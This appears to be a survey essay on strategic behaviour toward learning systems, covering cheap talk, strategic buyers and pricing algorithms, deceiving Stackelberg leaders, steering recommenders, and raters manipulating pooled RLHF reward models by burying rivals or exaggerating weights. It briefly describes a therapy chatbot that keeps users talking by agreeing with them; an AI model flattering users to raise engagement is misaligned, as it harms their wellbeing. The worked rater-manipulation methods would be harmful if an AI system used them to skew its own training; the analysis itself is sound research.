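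People may reveal more than equilibrium predicts partly because the game is difficult. *Cheap Talk Games* reports that Taiwanese participants also revealed too much, but came closer to equilibrium when the game had three possible numbers instead of five. A moral dislike of lying seems to explain less. *Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling matched the sender's best response to her beliefs about others. If so, people may become less truthful once they better understand how an AI uses their answers.

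### Learning algorithms in the same game

An equilibrium describes players who have finished adapting to each other, which learning systems may never do. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learning algorithm as the sender, the reverse of the scheduling example. The sender uses Q-learning, which means it keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message for each value of t, usually sends the message with the best estimate, and occasionally tries another. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy and responds to it as well as possible.

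Calvano and colleagues prove that when b is above a small threshold and the algorithm rarely experiments, it never settles on a Crawford-Sobel equilibrium. In simulations with b at 0.1 and 0.2, the sender grouped the highest values of t together and reported the lower ones almost exactly, using messages whose meanings kept changing. The sender would learn to send the message for a slightly higher value, the receiver would lower its response to that message, and the sender would switch to another. Both did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

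This result depends on a receiver that keeps up with the changing code. A person who learns by trial and error how to steer her feed resembles the algorithmic sender. A recommender that constantly updates its interpretation of her clicks might keep up with her, but a chatbot developer who trains on ratings from months ago would not. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower receiver would learn less and communication might even collapse into babbling. In simulations described by Babichenko and colleagues, where both sides were learning algorithms, play settled on the most efficient equilibrium. Learning can therefore exceed the equilibrium limit, but there is little reason to expect this in general.

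Calvano and colleagues also found that experimentation can lead a sender to exaggerate even when the two sides have the same interests. A receiver that knows some messages are random responds more cautiously to all of them by staying closer to the average. A sender who shares its aims can then improve the result by overstating. Similarly, a learner that discounts ratings because many are careless could give a well-meaning rater a reason to exaggerate.

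Language models behave more like the naive human senders. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the values of t and b and the payoff rule, and asked them to send a message. Most models stated t + b, even when told to maximise their own payoff. A receiver that knows b can subtract it and recover t. Some models could be vaguer, using the equilibrium intervals, when the researchers told them how many intervals there should be.

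At b = 0.08, the models' openness left them with a median loss of about 0.0075, while a sender in the best equilibrium would lose about 0.033. Exaggeration reveals as much as honesty when the receiver can predict it. A person who let such a model report for her would get much of the benefit of the binding promise she cannot make herself, as long as the receiver knew b and expected her to leave the model's messages unchanged.

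### Which parts of AI training are cheap talk?

Ratings and comparisons fit the model fairly well, because pressing thumbs-down takes no more effort than pressing thumbs-up and nobody can check which answer a rater truly prefers. The formula for the number of intervals suggests how much detail is worth asking for. A strategic person can use all five levels of a five-star scale informatively only if b is below 0.025. At b = 0.1, a question with two answers can convey as much as any longer scale.

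The model assumes that the receiver accounts for the sender's incentives when interpreting each message and acts on what it infers. Many learners take messages more literally. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula treats each choice as a sincere, if noisy, preference, and a rater may know this before she answers. If the scheduler promised to grant any request up to ten days, the worker would ask for t + b whenever that fell within the limit. With b = 0.1, the scheduler would usually allot a day too much, but its allotments would reflect almost every difference between tasks. Its average loss would be about 0.009, less than a third of its loss in the best equilibrium.

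Goltsman and colleagues show that the best rule a receiver can commit to is to grant the sender's request up to a cap of 1 − b, here nine days. Compared with granting any request up to ten days, this lowers the scheduler's loss slightly further, to 0.0087, but raises the worker's from about 0.0003 to 0.0027. Commitment matters more when the conflict is larger. At b = 0.25, where a single message conveys nothing in equilibrium, the best such rule halves the scheduler's loss. But the scheduler must keep to the rule even though a request for five days reveals that the task needs four. A developer who can reuse old ratings in any way when training the next model has not committed to such a rule.

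The assumption that both sides know b is less realistic. Users often do not know what a company has trained its system to maximise, and the learner does not know how far each user's wishes differ from its aim. A request for six days could come from someone who needs five and wants one extra, or from someone who needs three and wants three extra, so the scheduler cannot correct for the bias.

Real preferences also rarely fit on a single scale. Babichenko and colleagues prove that with many possible states and actions, even deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than it could get by ignoring the sender is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The Crawford-Sobel formula therefore cannot predict how many bits of honest information a chatbot user will provide. Experiments give much better support to its more general lesson, that a sender can credibly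 communicate less detail when its interests conflict more with the receiver's.

Demonstrations and many clicks are not cheap talk, because the person bears the consequences of her own behaviour. The worker loses nothing by saying that a three-day task takes four days, but if the scheduler learns from how long she actually takes, she has to spend an extra day on the task to mislead it. Similarly, a viewer who hides her taste for a clip has to skip something she would have enjoyed.

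## What does a person do when her choices teach a learner with other aims?

A person who misleads a learner through her own behaviour is worse off at first, but she may gain overall, because she makes the sacrifice once and the learner may act on the false impression for months. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how much she cares about the future.

### A buyer who refuses a good price

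Suppose an online shop offers a customer the same product in three successive weeks, and it is worth 0.8 to her each time. The first price is 0.5. If she buys, the shop's pricing algorithm keeps the price at 0.5. If she refuses, it infers that 0.5 was too much and charges 0.2 in the remaining weeks. Let d be her discount factor, which is how much a gain next week is worth to her compared with the same gain now. Her two options are worth

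buy every week: 0.3 + 0.3d + 0.3d²

refuse once, then buy: 0.6d + 0.6d²

If she refuses, she gives up 0.3 in the first week and gains an extra 0.3 in each of the other two. Refusing is worthwhile when d + d² exceeds 1, or when d is above about 0.62. The shop then collects 0.4 over the three weeks instead of 1.5. With only two weeks, refusing would never be worthwhile, and with an unlimited number it would be worthwhile whenever d is above 0.5.

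*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange auctions the right to show an advertisement on it. Many of these auctions attract only one bidder, so only the seller's minimum price keeps the price up, and the seller wants to learn how high to set it. An advertiser may want thousands of these slots a day, so it has good reason to think ahead. Amin and colleagues cite Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), who found that bidders in search-advertising auctions behaved strategically and that this lowered the seller's revenue.

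A standard learning algorithm would work badly for the seller here. Such algorithms are designed for low regret, meaning that they earn nearly as much as the best single price would have earned given the buyer's responses. If she refuses every price above 0.01, the best price in hindsight is 0.01, and an algorithm that settles on it has almost no regret. An algorithm that does better by this measure reaches the low price sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, who accepts any price below her value. They call the shortfall strategic regret.

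A buyer has a reason to refuse a price she likes only because she will come back. If each buyer came once, and the seller set each price using only earlier buyers' choices, no buyer would have that reason.

### Why the seller needs an impatient buyer

Amin and colleagues measure a buyer's patience by her horizon, the sum of her discount factors over all rounds. With d = 0.9, the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … approaches 10, so she plans roughly as if ten rounds mattered. They prove that for any algorithm the seller announces, some buyer will cause it strategic regret of at least a twelfth of her horizon, with values and prices on a scale from 0 to 1. For a buyer with d = 0.9, this minimum stays below one unit however many rounds they trade. For a buyer who values all 10,000 rounds equally, it is 833, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

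The proof treats the pricing algorithm as a menu. A buyer can always act as if she had a different value, so she in effect chooses among the sequences of prices and purchases that the algorithm produces for different buyers. For a fully patient buyer, this is like a single sale, in which no seller can collect nearly the full value from everyone. A fixed price of 0.5, for example, collects nothing from a buyer whose value is 0.49 and only half the value from a buyer whose value is 1.

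The seller can still learn what a patient buyer would pay by offering random prices that ignore her past responses. She then has no reason to refuse a price below her value, so her choices soon reveal that value. But he cannot profit from the knowledge, because a buyer who expected him to use it would have answered differently.

Learning can work when buyers are impatient. Amin and colleagues first give an algorithm called Monotone for a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at a price of 1, lowers the price after each refusal, and never raises it. The buyer can hold out for a lower price, but each refusal lowers it so little that an impatient buyer soon gives in. For 10,000 rounds, their formula lowers the price by about 1% after each refusal. The table applies Monotone to a buyer whose value is 0.8.

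| Buyer | Refusals before she starts buying | Price she then pays | Seller's revenue as a share of her total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 23 | 0.80 | 99% |
| Strategic, d = 0.9 | 32 | 0.73 | 91% |
| Strategic, d = 0.99 | 92 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Strategic, d = 0.999 | 263 | 0.07 | 9% |

A second algorithm, Phased, handles a buyer whose value varies from round to round. Each phase is twice as long as the one before. At the start of a phase, the algorithm offers every candidate price a set number of times, and for the rest of the phase it charges the price that earned most in those trials. After the trials, she has no reason to lie, because her choices no longer affect any price. During the trials, she can gain by lying, but only if she does it many times. Suppose the candidate prices are 0.2 and 0.5, her value stays at 0.8, and each price gets 32 trials, with 0.5 coming last. To make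 0.2 look more profitable, she must refuse 0.5 at least 20 times. With d = 0.9, those refusals cost her about seven times what she gains from the lower price afterwards. The long trials therefore discourage lying as well as producing accurate estimates.

A seller could also wait before reacting. If the shop's customer has d = 0.9 and buys every week indefinitely, a single refusal stops being worthwhile once the price cut arrives 22 or more weeks later. This works in theory because discounting makes distant gains worth little. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, doubt that it would work on ordinary users of online platforms. They think these users consider how a platform uses their data without much regard for when the consequences will arrive. If that is right, a slow learner would deter an advertiser's bidding software more than a person who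 avoids a video because "the algorithm will remember".

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The shop and its customer both gain from a sale, even if they disagree about the price. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a conflict in which the players share no interests. They start from the assistance game and reverse the learner's payoff, so that the learner loses whatever the informed player gains (a zero-sum game). Their main application is computer security, where an intruder may want to find payment details or shut down machinery, and a defender who knew which would know what to protect.

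The attacker knows θ, which describes his objective, while the defender has only a probability for each possible θ. At each step they act simultaneously, then both see the actions and the new state of the system. Neither sees any rewards during play, because these would reveal θ. The attacker wants to pursue his objective, but every action he takes also gives the defender evidence about it.

Zhang and colleagues solve the game by calculating the value of each position to the attacker. A position consists of the state of the system and the defender's current belief about θ. A plan for the attacker gives the probability of each action for each θ he might have. For each plan, they find the defence that minimises the attacker's total, which is his immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next position. The position's value is the highest of these minimum totals. Because the next position's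 value depends on the one after it, they start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the values stop changing, which they prove will happen.

The attacker can hide their objective by influencing how the defender's belief about it changes from one position to the next. An action reveals the objective if only attackers with that objective would take it, and reveals nothing if attackers with every possible objective would take it equally often. A good plan sometimes includes an action the attacker likes less, because attackers with other objectives would take it too.

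The defender can't use the same calculation, because updating her belief requires knowing the attacker's plan. Zhang and colleagues have her solve a related problem, the dual game, which replaces the belief with a list of numbers, one for each possible θ. She can update this list from the actions and states she observes.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery on two nights. Robbing the museum is worth θ to the thief and robbing the gallery is worth 1 − θ, but he gets half as much if the guard is there. His true θ is 2/3, so he prefers the museum. If the guard relies on an old record in which the thief preferred the gallery, he waits there both nights, and the thief robs the museum twice for a total of 4/3. In their solution, the guard tosses a coin to choose on the first night, sees the thief go to the museum, and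 waits there on the second. The thief then gets 1/2 on average the first night and 1/3 the second, or 5/6 in total.

However, this thief does not try to hide his preference. If he expects the guard to assume his first choice shows his true preference, he should rob the gallery first. That earns him only 1/4 on the first night, but it sends the guard to the gallery on the second, and he takes 2/3 from the museum. His total is 11/12, so the strategies in the example are not an equilibrium when both nights count equally.

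Suppose the guard thinks θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. In equilibrium, the thief picks his first target at random, which reveals nothing. The guard returns to that target with probability 7/8 instead of going there for certain. The thief earns 7/8 in total.

| Situation | First night | Second night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard knows θ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The guard learns, the thief does not hide | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
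| Equilibrium | 3/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| The guard learns and is fooled | 1/4 | 2/3 | 11/12 |
| The guard trusts an outdated record | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The thief gives up 1/8 on the first night to keep his secret, and he recovers it only by acting openly on the second. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about longer games, where an attacker "can only deceive for so long" before he has to go after what he wants.

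They also tested their method on simulated computer networks with 6 to 10 nodes, using 20 random networks of each size and ten possible objectives. Attackers earned less against a defender who learned during the attack than against one who relied on an objective inferred from earlier attacks. This comparison favors the method, because the second defender was usually certain of the wrong objective. A defender who was uncertain of the objective but did not try to learn it would have been a harder test.

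### Behaving like someone with other preferences

Most conflicts between a person and a learner leave room for both to gain, and this can give the person more scope for deception. Researchers often model the learner as the leader in a Stackelberg game, where the leader commits to a strategy and the follower, here the person, sees it and responds. To choose well, the leader needs to know what the follower wants, so it tries out strategies and records the responses. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, point out that the follower can mislead the leader by consistently responding as someone with different preferences would.

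In their example, rangers divide their time between two conservation areas, and a poacher chooses one to attack. In some seasons animals from the first area fetch a high price (the poacher is type A), and in others both areas are equally attractive to him (type B). The rangers' best strategy against type A is to spend three quarters of their time in the first area, which gives him an average payoff of 0. Against type B, they should split their time equally. If a type A poacher responds to every patrol plan as type B would, the rangers will settle on an equal split. His average payoff will then be 1 instead of 0, and the rangers' payoff against him will fall from 1/2 to 0.

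The rangers can stop this by spending very slightly more than half their time in the first area when the poacher seems to be type B. A real type B poacher then prefers the second area, which lowers the rangers' payoff by only 0.005. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would have to attack the second area too and would lose 1/3 on average, so he does better by acting as type A. Such remedies are hard to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the leader's best policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomize over strategies and considers only policies that give followers no reason to pretend.

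A leader's maximin value is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower, by acting on suitable false preferences, can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least this much, but none that gives it less. The paper also shows how to compute these false preferences efficiently.

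A small game from their paper can describe a video service that decides what share of sessions carry ads. The service earns 1 from a session with ads and 0 from one without. The viewer gets 0 from a session with ads and 1 from one without, or she can leave for something worth 0.1. If she stays whenever staying is at least as good as leaving, the service puts ads in 90% of sessions and she gets 0.1 on average. If she behaves as if leaving were worth 0.99, the service puts ads in only 1% of sessions and she gets 0.99. The service's average earnings fall from 0.9 to 0.01, close to the 0 it can guarantee itself.

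The service cannot tell her apart from a viewer who hates advertisements. But the calculation covers only what happens after the service has finished learning. While it tries out advertisements in half its sessions, she has to leave and get 0.1, although staying would give her 0.5. As with the buyer, the pretence benefits her overall only if she is patient enough.

She also seems to need to know what the service earns in each case. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that she can learn this by experiment. If she can present a series of false preferences and see how the leader responds to each, the number of trials she needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The leader must take each trial for a new person, which is plausible on a website where anyone can open several accounts. Chen and colleagues also describe 2022 work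 by Haghtalab and colleagues on the opposite case, in which a leader who doesn't discount the future can induce truthful responses from a follower who does.

Deception can benefit the leader as well as the follower. Gan and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a leader who expects betrayal also betrays, and each side gets −2. If the follower convincingly pretends to enjoy cooperation, the leader cooperates and each side gets −1. To maintain the pretence, the follower has to keep cooperating, even though he would get more in any single round by betraying the leader.

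### Steering a recommender

Recommenders and their users have enough in common for this kind of benefit to arise regularly. In a large online survey, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (*Recommending to Strategic Users*, 2023) found that people choose content partly to influence what they will see later. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry explain how such choices can help both sides.

In their example, a film service gets a payoff of 1 for every click. The user gets 1 from clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 from clicking on one she dislikes. The service assumes that everyone belongs to one of three groups, who watch only horror, only comedy, or both. Suppose a user likes 60% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only group. The service then classifies her as watching both and makes half her feed comedies,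 and she clicks on about 35 of every 100 recommendations. If she ignores the comedies, the service classifies her as horror-only and makes 99% of her feed horror. She now clicks on about 59 of every 100, so she and the service both gain.

Her behaviour misrepresents her taste in comedies but improves the service's decisions, because its three groups are too crude to describe her. If everything she liked were horror, she could click honestly and get the same feed. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's long-run payoff under two conditions. The platform's payoff must depend only on how much she engages, and she must value that same engagement positively for items she likes and negatively for items she dislikes. She and the platform then both benefit from a feed full of items she will choose.

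The benefit lasts only as long as the service keeps the same algorithm. Suppose it considers showing fewer violent films, which include most of the horror she likes. In its records she never watches comedies, so it predicts that her clicks will collapse. But she might start clicking on the comedies she had been ignoring, and the number of clicks might even rise. Cen and colleagues prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even when the algorithm changes very little and the service's set of user models is rich enough to describe almost any behaviour. The service may also lose clicks by adding a new user group. If that group matches her strategic clicks more closely but comes with a worse feed, she has to find another way to steer what she is shown.

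A platform might try to get around this by recording something users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on each post. Cen and colleagues expect users to find out and start managing their pauses as well. They suggest instead that platforms let people choose between several algorithms and give feedback directly.

Haupt and colleagues model the start of a user's time on a platform. The system commits to a recommendation policy and shows her some initial content, and her choices determine what it recommends afterwards. According to a later paper by Shirali (2025), *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, users in this model tend to exaggerate what distinguishes them from people with other tastes. A jazz fan who also enjoys current hits might skip them, because nearly everyone plays them and playing them would make her look like an average listener.

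An abstract for a talk on this work at Caltech's Linde Institute lists three remedies. The system can use what it already knows about the distribution of tastes. It can tell users that it will not base recommendations on content that everyone likes, which would let the jazz fan play the hits without worrying. It can also start with somewhat personalised content that she will still probably enjoy. According to the abstract, these changes improve recommendations on average and for minority groups.

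### How far ahead a user has to look

The film service and its user both wanted more clicks, but Shirali considers a platform that makes money from its user's weaknesses. In this model, a deliberate part of her mind decides whether to start something, and an impulsive part decides how long she continues. The algorithm maximises the time she spends. For example, she opens a music service to play calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Those songs keep her listening longer, so the service tends to recommend them. Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot that keeps its user talking by agreeing with her, even though this delays her progress.

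Suppose that each time she accepts calm music it is worth 10 to her, and each time she accepts the singer it is worth 8. Suppose also that most listeners prefer the singer, so that the service recommends the singer unless it learns otherwise. If she always accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time, but the refusal distinguishes her from the singer's other fans and she gets 10 from then on. Refusing is better when

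10d/(1 − d) > 8/(1 − d),

so when d is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − d), which here must be more than 5 interactions. In general, if the content she wants is worth r(b) and the tempting content r(a), the critical horizon is

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

The shop's customer faces the same trade-off if she buys indefinitely. She gains 0.6 from buying at the low price and 0.3 from buying at the high price, so her critical horizon is 0.6/0.3 = 2 rounds, which corresponds to the threshold d = 0.5.

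She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting content is almost as good as what she wants. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her instead of 8, she would have to look 20 interactions ahead. A user who doesn't look as far ahead as the critical horizon accepts the singer every time, so her behaviour gives the service no reason to change. She loses little in each interaction, but over 100 of them at the original values she gets 800, while a user who refused once at the start gets 990. When enough listeners share her preference and act on it, the service recommends calm music from the start and none of them needs to look ahead.

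Shirali then gives the user a button that is slightly inconvenient to press. Pressing it only tells the service that she is not interested, but it means she no longer has to refuse the singer every time. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 20 minutes on average and calm music for 10, and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1. Her best strategy is to press it when the service recommends the singer, and to accept the singer just under half the time. Calm music then brings the service more listening time, because she always accepts it. The first interaction is now worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 to her instead of 0, and her critical horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The button would not help if pressing it lowered her payoff by 4 or more.

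The button would achieve nothing if she went on accepting the singer every time. The service would know that she preferred calm music, but it would still get 20 minutes from the singer and 10 from the alternative. The button lets the service learn her preference quickly, and her willingness to turn the singer down gives it a reason to act on that preference. A "not interested" button on a platform that maximises viewing time may therefore have little effect unless the people who press it also watch less of what they say they don't want.

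This user's strategy reduces what the platform earns from her, while the horror fan's increases it. Both users avoid content they would enjoy, so the platform cannot infer from the avoidance alone whether a user is correcting its mistakes or protecting herself from its aims.

### What each model assumes the person knows

These results depend on what the person knows about the learner, and most of the models assume that she knows a great deal.

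| Model | What the person knows about the learner | What the learner knows about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | The whole pricing algorithm, which the seller announces in advance | Only the range in which her value lies |
| Zhang and colleagues | The learner's payoffs and its initial beliefs | Her possible objectives and how likely each one is |
| Birmpas and colleagues | The learner's payoffs | Nothing, except through her responses |
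| Chen and colleagues | Nothing at first, but she can test its reactions | Nothing, except what she claims |
| Cen, Ilyas and Mądry | The algorithm and every user model it considers | A fixed set of user models, which may not include hers |
| Shirali | How the algorithm will respond, and how common each kind of user is | How each kind of user behaves, and how common each is |

An advertiser's bidding software deals with the same seller thousands of times a day, so it could come close to the knowledge that Amin and colleagues assume, but a person looking for a film could not. Boutilier and colleagues expect that users will rarely consider the full complexity of a recommender system. But people don't need a complete model of the system to start adapting to it. In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, listeners changed their clicks after being told one fact about the algorithm.

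Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest that the problems they describe would get worse if users had an imperfect picture of the platform, but they leave that case to future work. An imperfect picture could reduce the problems or make them worse. Some users would not try to steer the platform, so their clicks would still reflect their tastes. Others would steer based on a mistaken idea of how it works. If the film service actually judged each film separately instead of sorting its users into three groups, the horror fan who ignored comedies would miss the few she liked and gain nothing, and the service would stop recommending them.

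## How does one rater pull a shared model towards herself?

The learners in the last two sections had objectives of their own, such as selling advertisements. The three users who shared a formality setting had a reason to mislead their learner even though its only objective was to serve them. That learner averaged their answers. Common ways of training modern AI systems on demonstrations and comparisons also amount to averaging reports or counting votes, often without the designer intending it.

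### Demonstrations that move the average

Suppose a delivery robot learns from a woman and a man what share of each trip to spend on back streets instead of the main road. She wants a share of 0.6, and he demonstrates a trip with a share of 0.4.

Fickinger and colleagues study a common version of inverse reinforcement learning that describes each trip τ by its features φ(τ), here just the share spent on back streets. The learner assumes that everyone has the same reward function, w·φ(τ), and that people take a trip with a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(τ)). It then looks for the weights w that make the N demonstrations most probable, which means maximising

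w·(φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) − N log Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all possible trips. The slope of log Z(w) is the average of φ over the trips that the model predicts. At the best w the slope of the whole expression is zero, so

predicted average of φ = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N.

A robot that follows the fitted model behaves, on average, like the average demonstration, which is why the method is called feature matching. To get her own ideal, one of N teachers should therefore show N times that ideal minus the sum of what the others show. If her ideal is 0.6 and the only other teacher shows 0.4, she should show 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The average is then 0.6, instead of the 0.5 it would be if she showed her true ideal.

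If he exaggerates too, both of their reports end up at the extremes, like those of the users in the formality example. The robot then uses a share of 0.5, the same as if both had reported honestly.

In a larger group, one teacher has less influence. If nine others show 0.4 on average, she would have to show 2.4 to get 0.6, but the most she can show is 1, which raises the average from 0.42 to 0.46. She could also supply more demonstrations than anyone else. Fickinger and colleagues point to both methods in the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose users sent it extreme messages in large numbers.

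Real demonstrations have many features, and a teacher can only show what is physically possible, so her best lie is the feasible demonstration closest to her target. Fickinger and colleagues prove that she can compute it in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. Their method describes a demonstration by how often it takes each action in each place at each step. The rules of movement are linear constraints on these frequencies, and the distance to the target is a sum of squares, so standard software can find the minimum. However, the solution may be a mixture of several routes, which a single demonstration cannot always reproduce.

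An earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues, also from 2020, used a similar program to search for the best lie on a simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares. Two people each gave the robot one 40-step demonstration. The strategic one valued the first feature at 0.9, the second at 1 and the third at 0, and she cared about both the reward she collected while demonstrating and what the robot did later. When her partner cared only about the third feature, the program found a demonstration that served her better than her honest one. When he cared only about the first, her honest demonstration was already the best response, presumably because his demonstration pushed the robot towards something she liked almost as much as her favourite.

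### How pooled comparisons become votes

When RLHF developers fit one Bradley-Terry-Luce reward model to comparisons pooled from many raters, the model does not account for who gave which answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting scores rank outputs by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it.

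The reason resembles the one for feature matching. The scores fit best when each output's predicted number of wins equals the number of comparisons it actually won. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the outputs that won more comparisons, which is the same as earning more Borda points, must have the higher scores.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each output any score. Real training does not meet these conditions exactly, so the Borda count is an approximation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) nevertheless treats the connection as established, and lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

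Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards a tactic called burying, in which a voter ranks a strong rival below candidates she likes less. Suppose five raters rank four possible answers to a prompt, and each ranking gives the answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order. Three raters prefer A, then B, C and D. The other two prefer B, then A, C and D. If everyone is honest, A wins with 13 points to B's 12. If one of B's two supporters keeps B first but puts A last, A falls to 11 points and B wins.

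| Answer | Points if all are honest | Points if one rater buries A | Points if all five bury their rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 |

B now wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to every other answer. The strategic rater changed only two of her six comparisons, by saying that C and D are better than A. She compared A and B honestly, so a developer who checked only the comparisons between those two leading answers would find nothing wrong. If all five raters falsely rank their favourite's rival last, C wins, even though all of them prefer both A and B to C.

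Burying may sometimes help the group, because honest Borda voting can ignore how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant lose a lot if it is left out. Honest comparisons would train the chatbot to mention the grant less. If a few low-income students buried the competing answers, the chatbot might serve its users better on average.

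### When the model does not always pick the winner

Burying benefits the rater in this example because the developer trains the model to give the answer with the highest score. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that instead chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities from the fitted Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. They show that everyone then does as well, on average, as if the model picked a rater at random for each question and copied her choice.

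Pooled RLHF is strategyproof if raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. A rater who lies about a question can only make the model choose her less preferred answer more often. In the example with four answers, the rater who buried A would improve B's chances against A, but she would lose more than she gained because the model would also choose C and D over A more often.

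The protection disappears when the answers also reveal how strong a preference is. A rater who would honestly pick the formal answer 73% of the time can raise its share by always picking it. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore bound how far the result can be off when raters are not perfectly consistent.

A chatbot falls between these two cases. It samples its answers, but its developer has trained it to favour the ones with high scores. The weaker the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the more often the chatbot gives the highest-scoring answer, and the more a rater can gain by burying a rival.

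### A separate reward model for each rater

A developer can avoid pooling by estimating each rater's reward function separately and then combining the estimates. This preserves information about how much each rater cares, but it also gives each rater a way to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two methods of this kind are not strategyproof, even with unlimited data. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes total reward, using cautious estimates where data are scarce, while MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the reward of whichever rater does worst.

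The proof for Pessimistic Social Welfare needs only two raters and two answers. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. A balanced answer scores 1/2 on both, and a dry answer scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer beats the dry answer by a total of 1 to 3/4. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to her, and its total falls to 1/2. The learner then chooses the dry answer, which raises the first rater's reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the other rater cares about both features equally, because the balanced answer again appears to be worth nothing to the first rater.

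This lie costs the group a quarter of its total reward, but Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all of it. In their construction, she claims to care about something that matters to nobody. For illustration, suppose there are eleven raters and the largest weight that anyone can report is 1. Ten of them care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh cares only about whether answers mention her employer's product, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about semicolons. The model has two possible answers:

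| | Accurate answer | Answer full of semicolons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0 |
| Mention of the product | 0 | 0.1 |
| Semicolons | 0 | 0.995 |
| Total reward if all are honest | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Total reward if the eleventh rater claims to care only about semicolons | 0.99 | 0.995 |

When she lies, the learner picks the answer full of semicolons. Her reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the group's true total reward falls from 0.99 to 0.1. If the product mention were even fainter and the semicolons slightly more numerous, the lie would still work and the group would lose almost all of its reward.

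The construction depends on the other raters caring very little about accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, a rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.1 would pick the accurate answer over the other one only about 52% of the time. The ten raters' combined weight on accuracy only equals the weight the eleventh can claim to give semicolons. If each of the ten gave accuracy a weight of 1, the accurate answer would have a total of 9.9, and no single lie could overturn it. Because the others' combined weight stays fixed however many of them there are, the average loss per rater shrinks as the group grows, although the share of the total that the group loses does not shrink.

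A developer could prevent this outcome by rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall size. The ten would then count as much as they could, but the developer would no longer know who cares more. Rescaling would not make the method strategyproof either, because in the example with detail and warmth, the dry answer would still win after the lie, by 0.53 to 0.50. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that full strategyproofness has a serious drawback of its own, and they propose a rule based on medians as a compromise.

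### What a rater would need to know

To choose the best lie, a rater needs to know what the others will report. If the woman training the delivery robot expects her partner to show 0.4 but he shows 0.6, her demonstration of 0.8 moves the robot to 0.7, when an honest 0.6 would have given her exactly what she wanted. In a large group, the risk of overshooting by much nearly disappears, because one person cannot move the average far. She then only has to know whether the others' average is above or below her ideal.

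Burying requires knowing which answer is the main rival. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested how much a voter can achieve with partial knowledge. More than 100,000 neural networks were trained to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks knew their own preferences but had only limited information about everyone else's, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first, or who would win if everyone was honest. Of the eight voting rules tested, Borda was among those that were highly manipulable, while instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was much more resistant.

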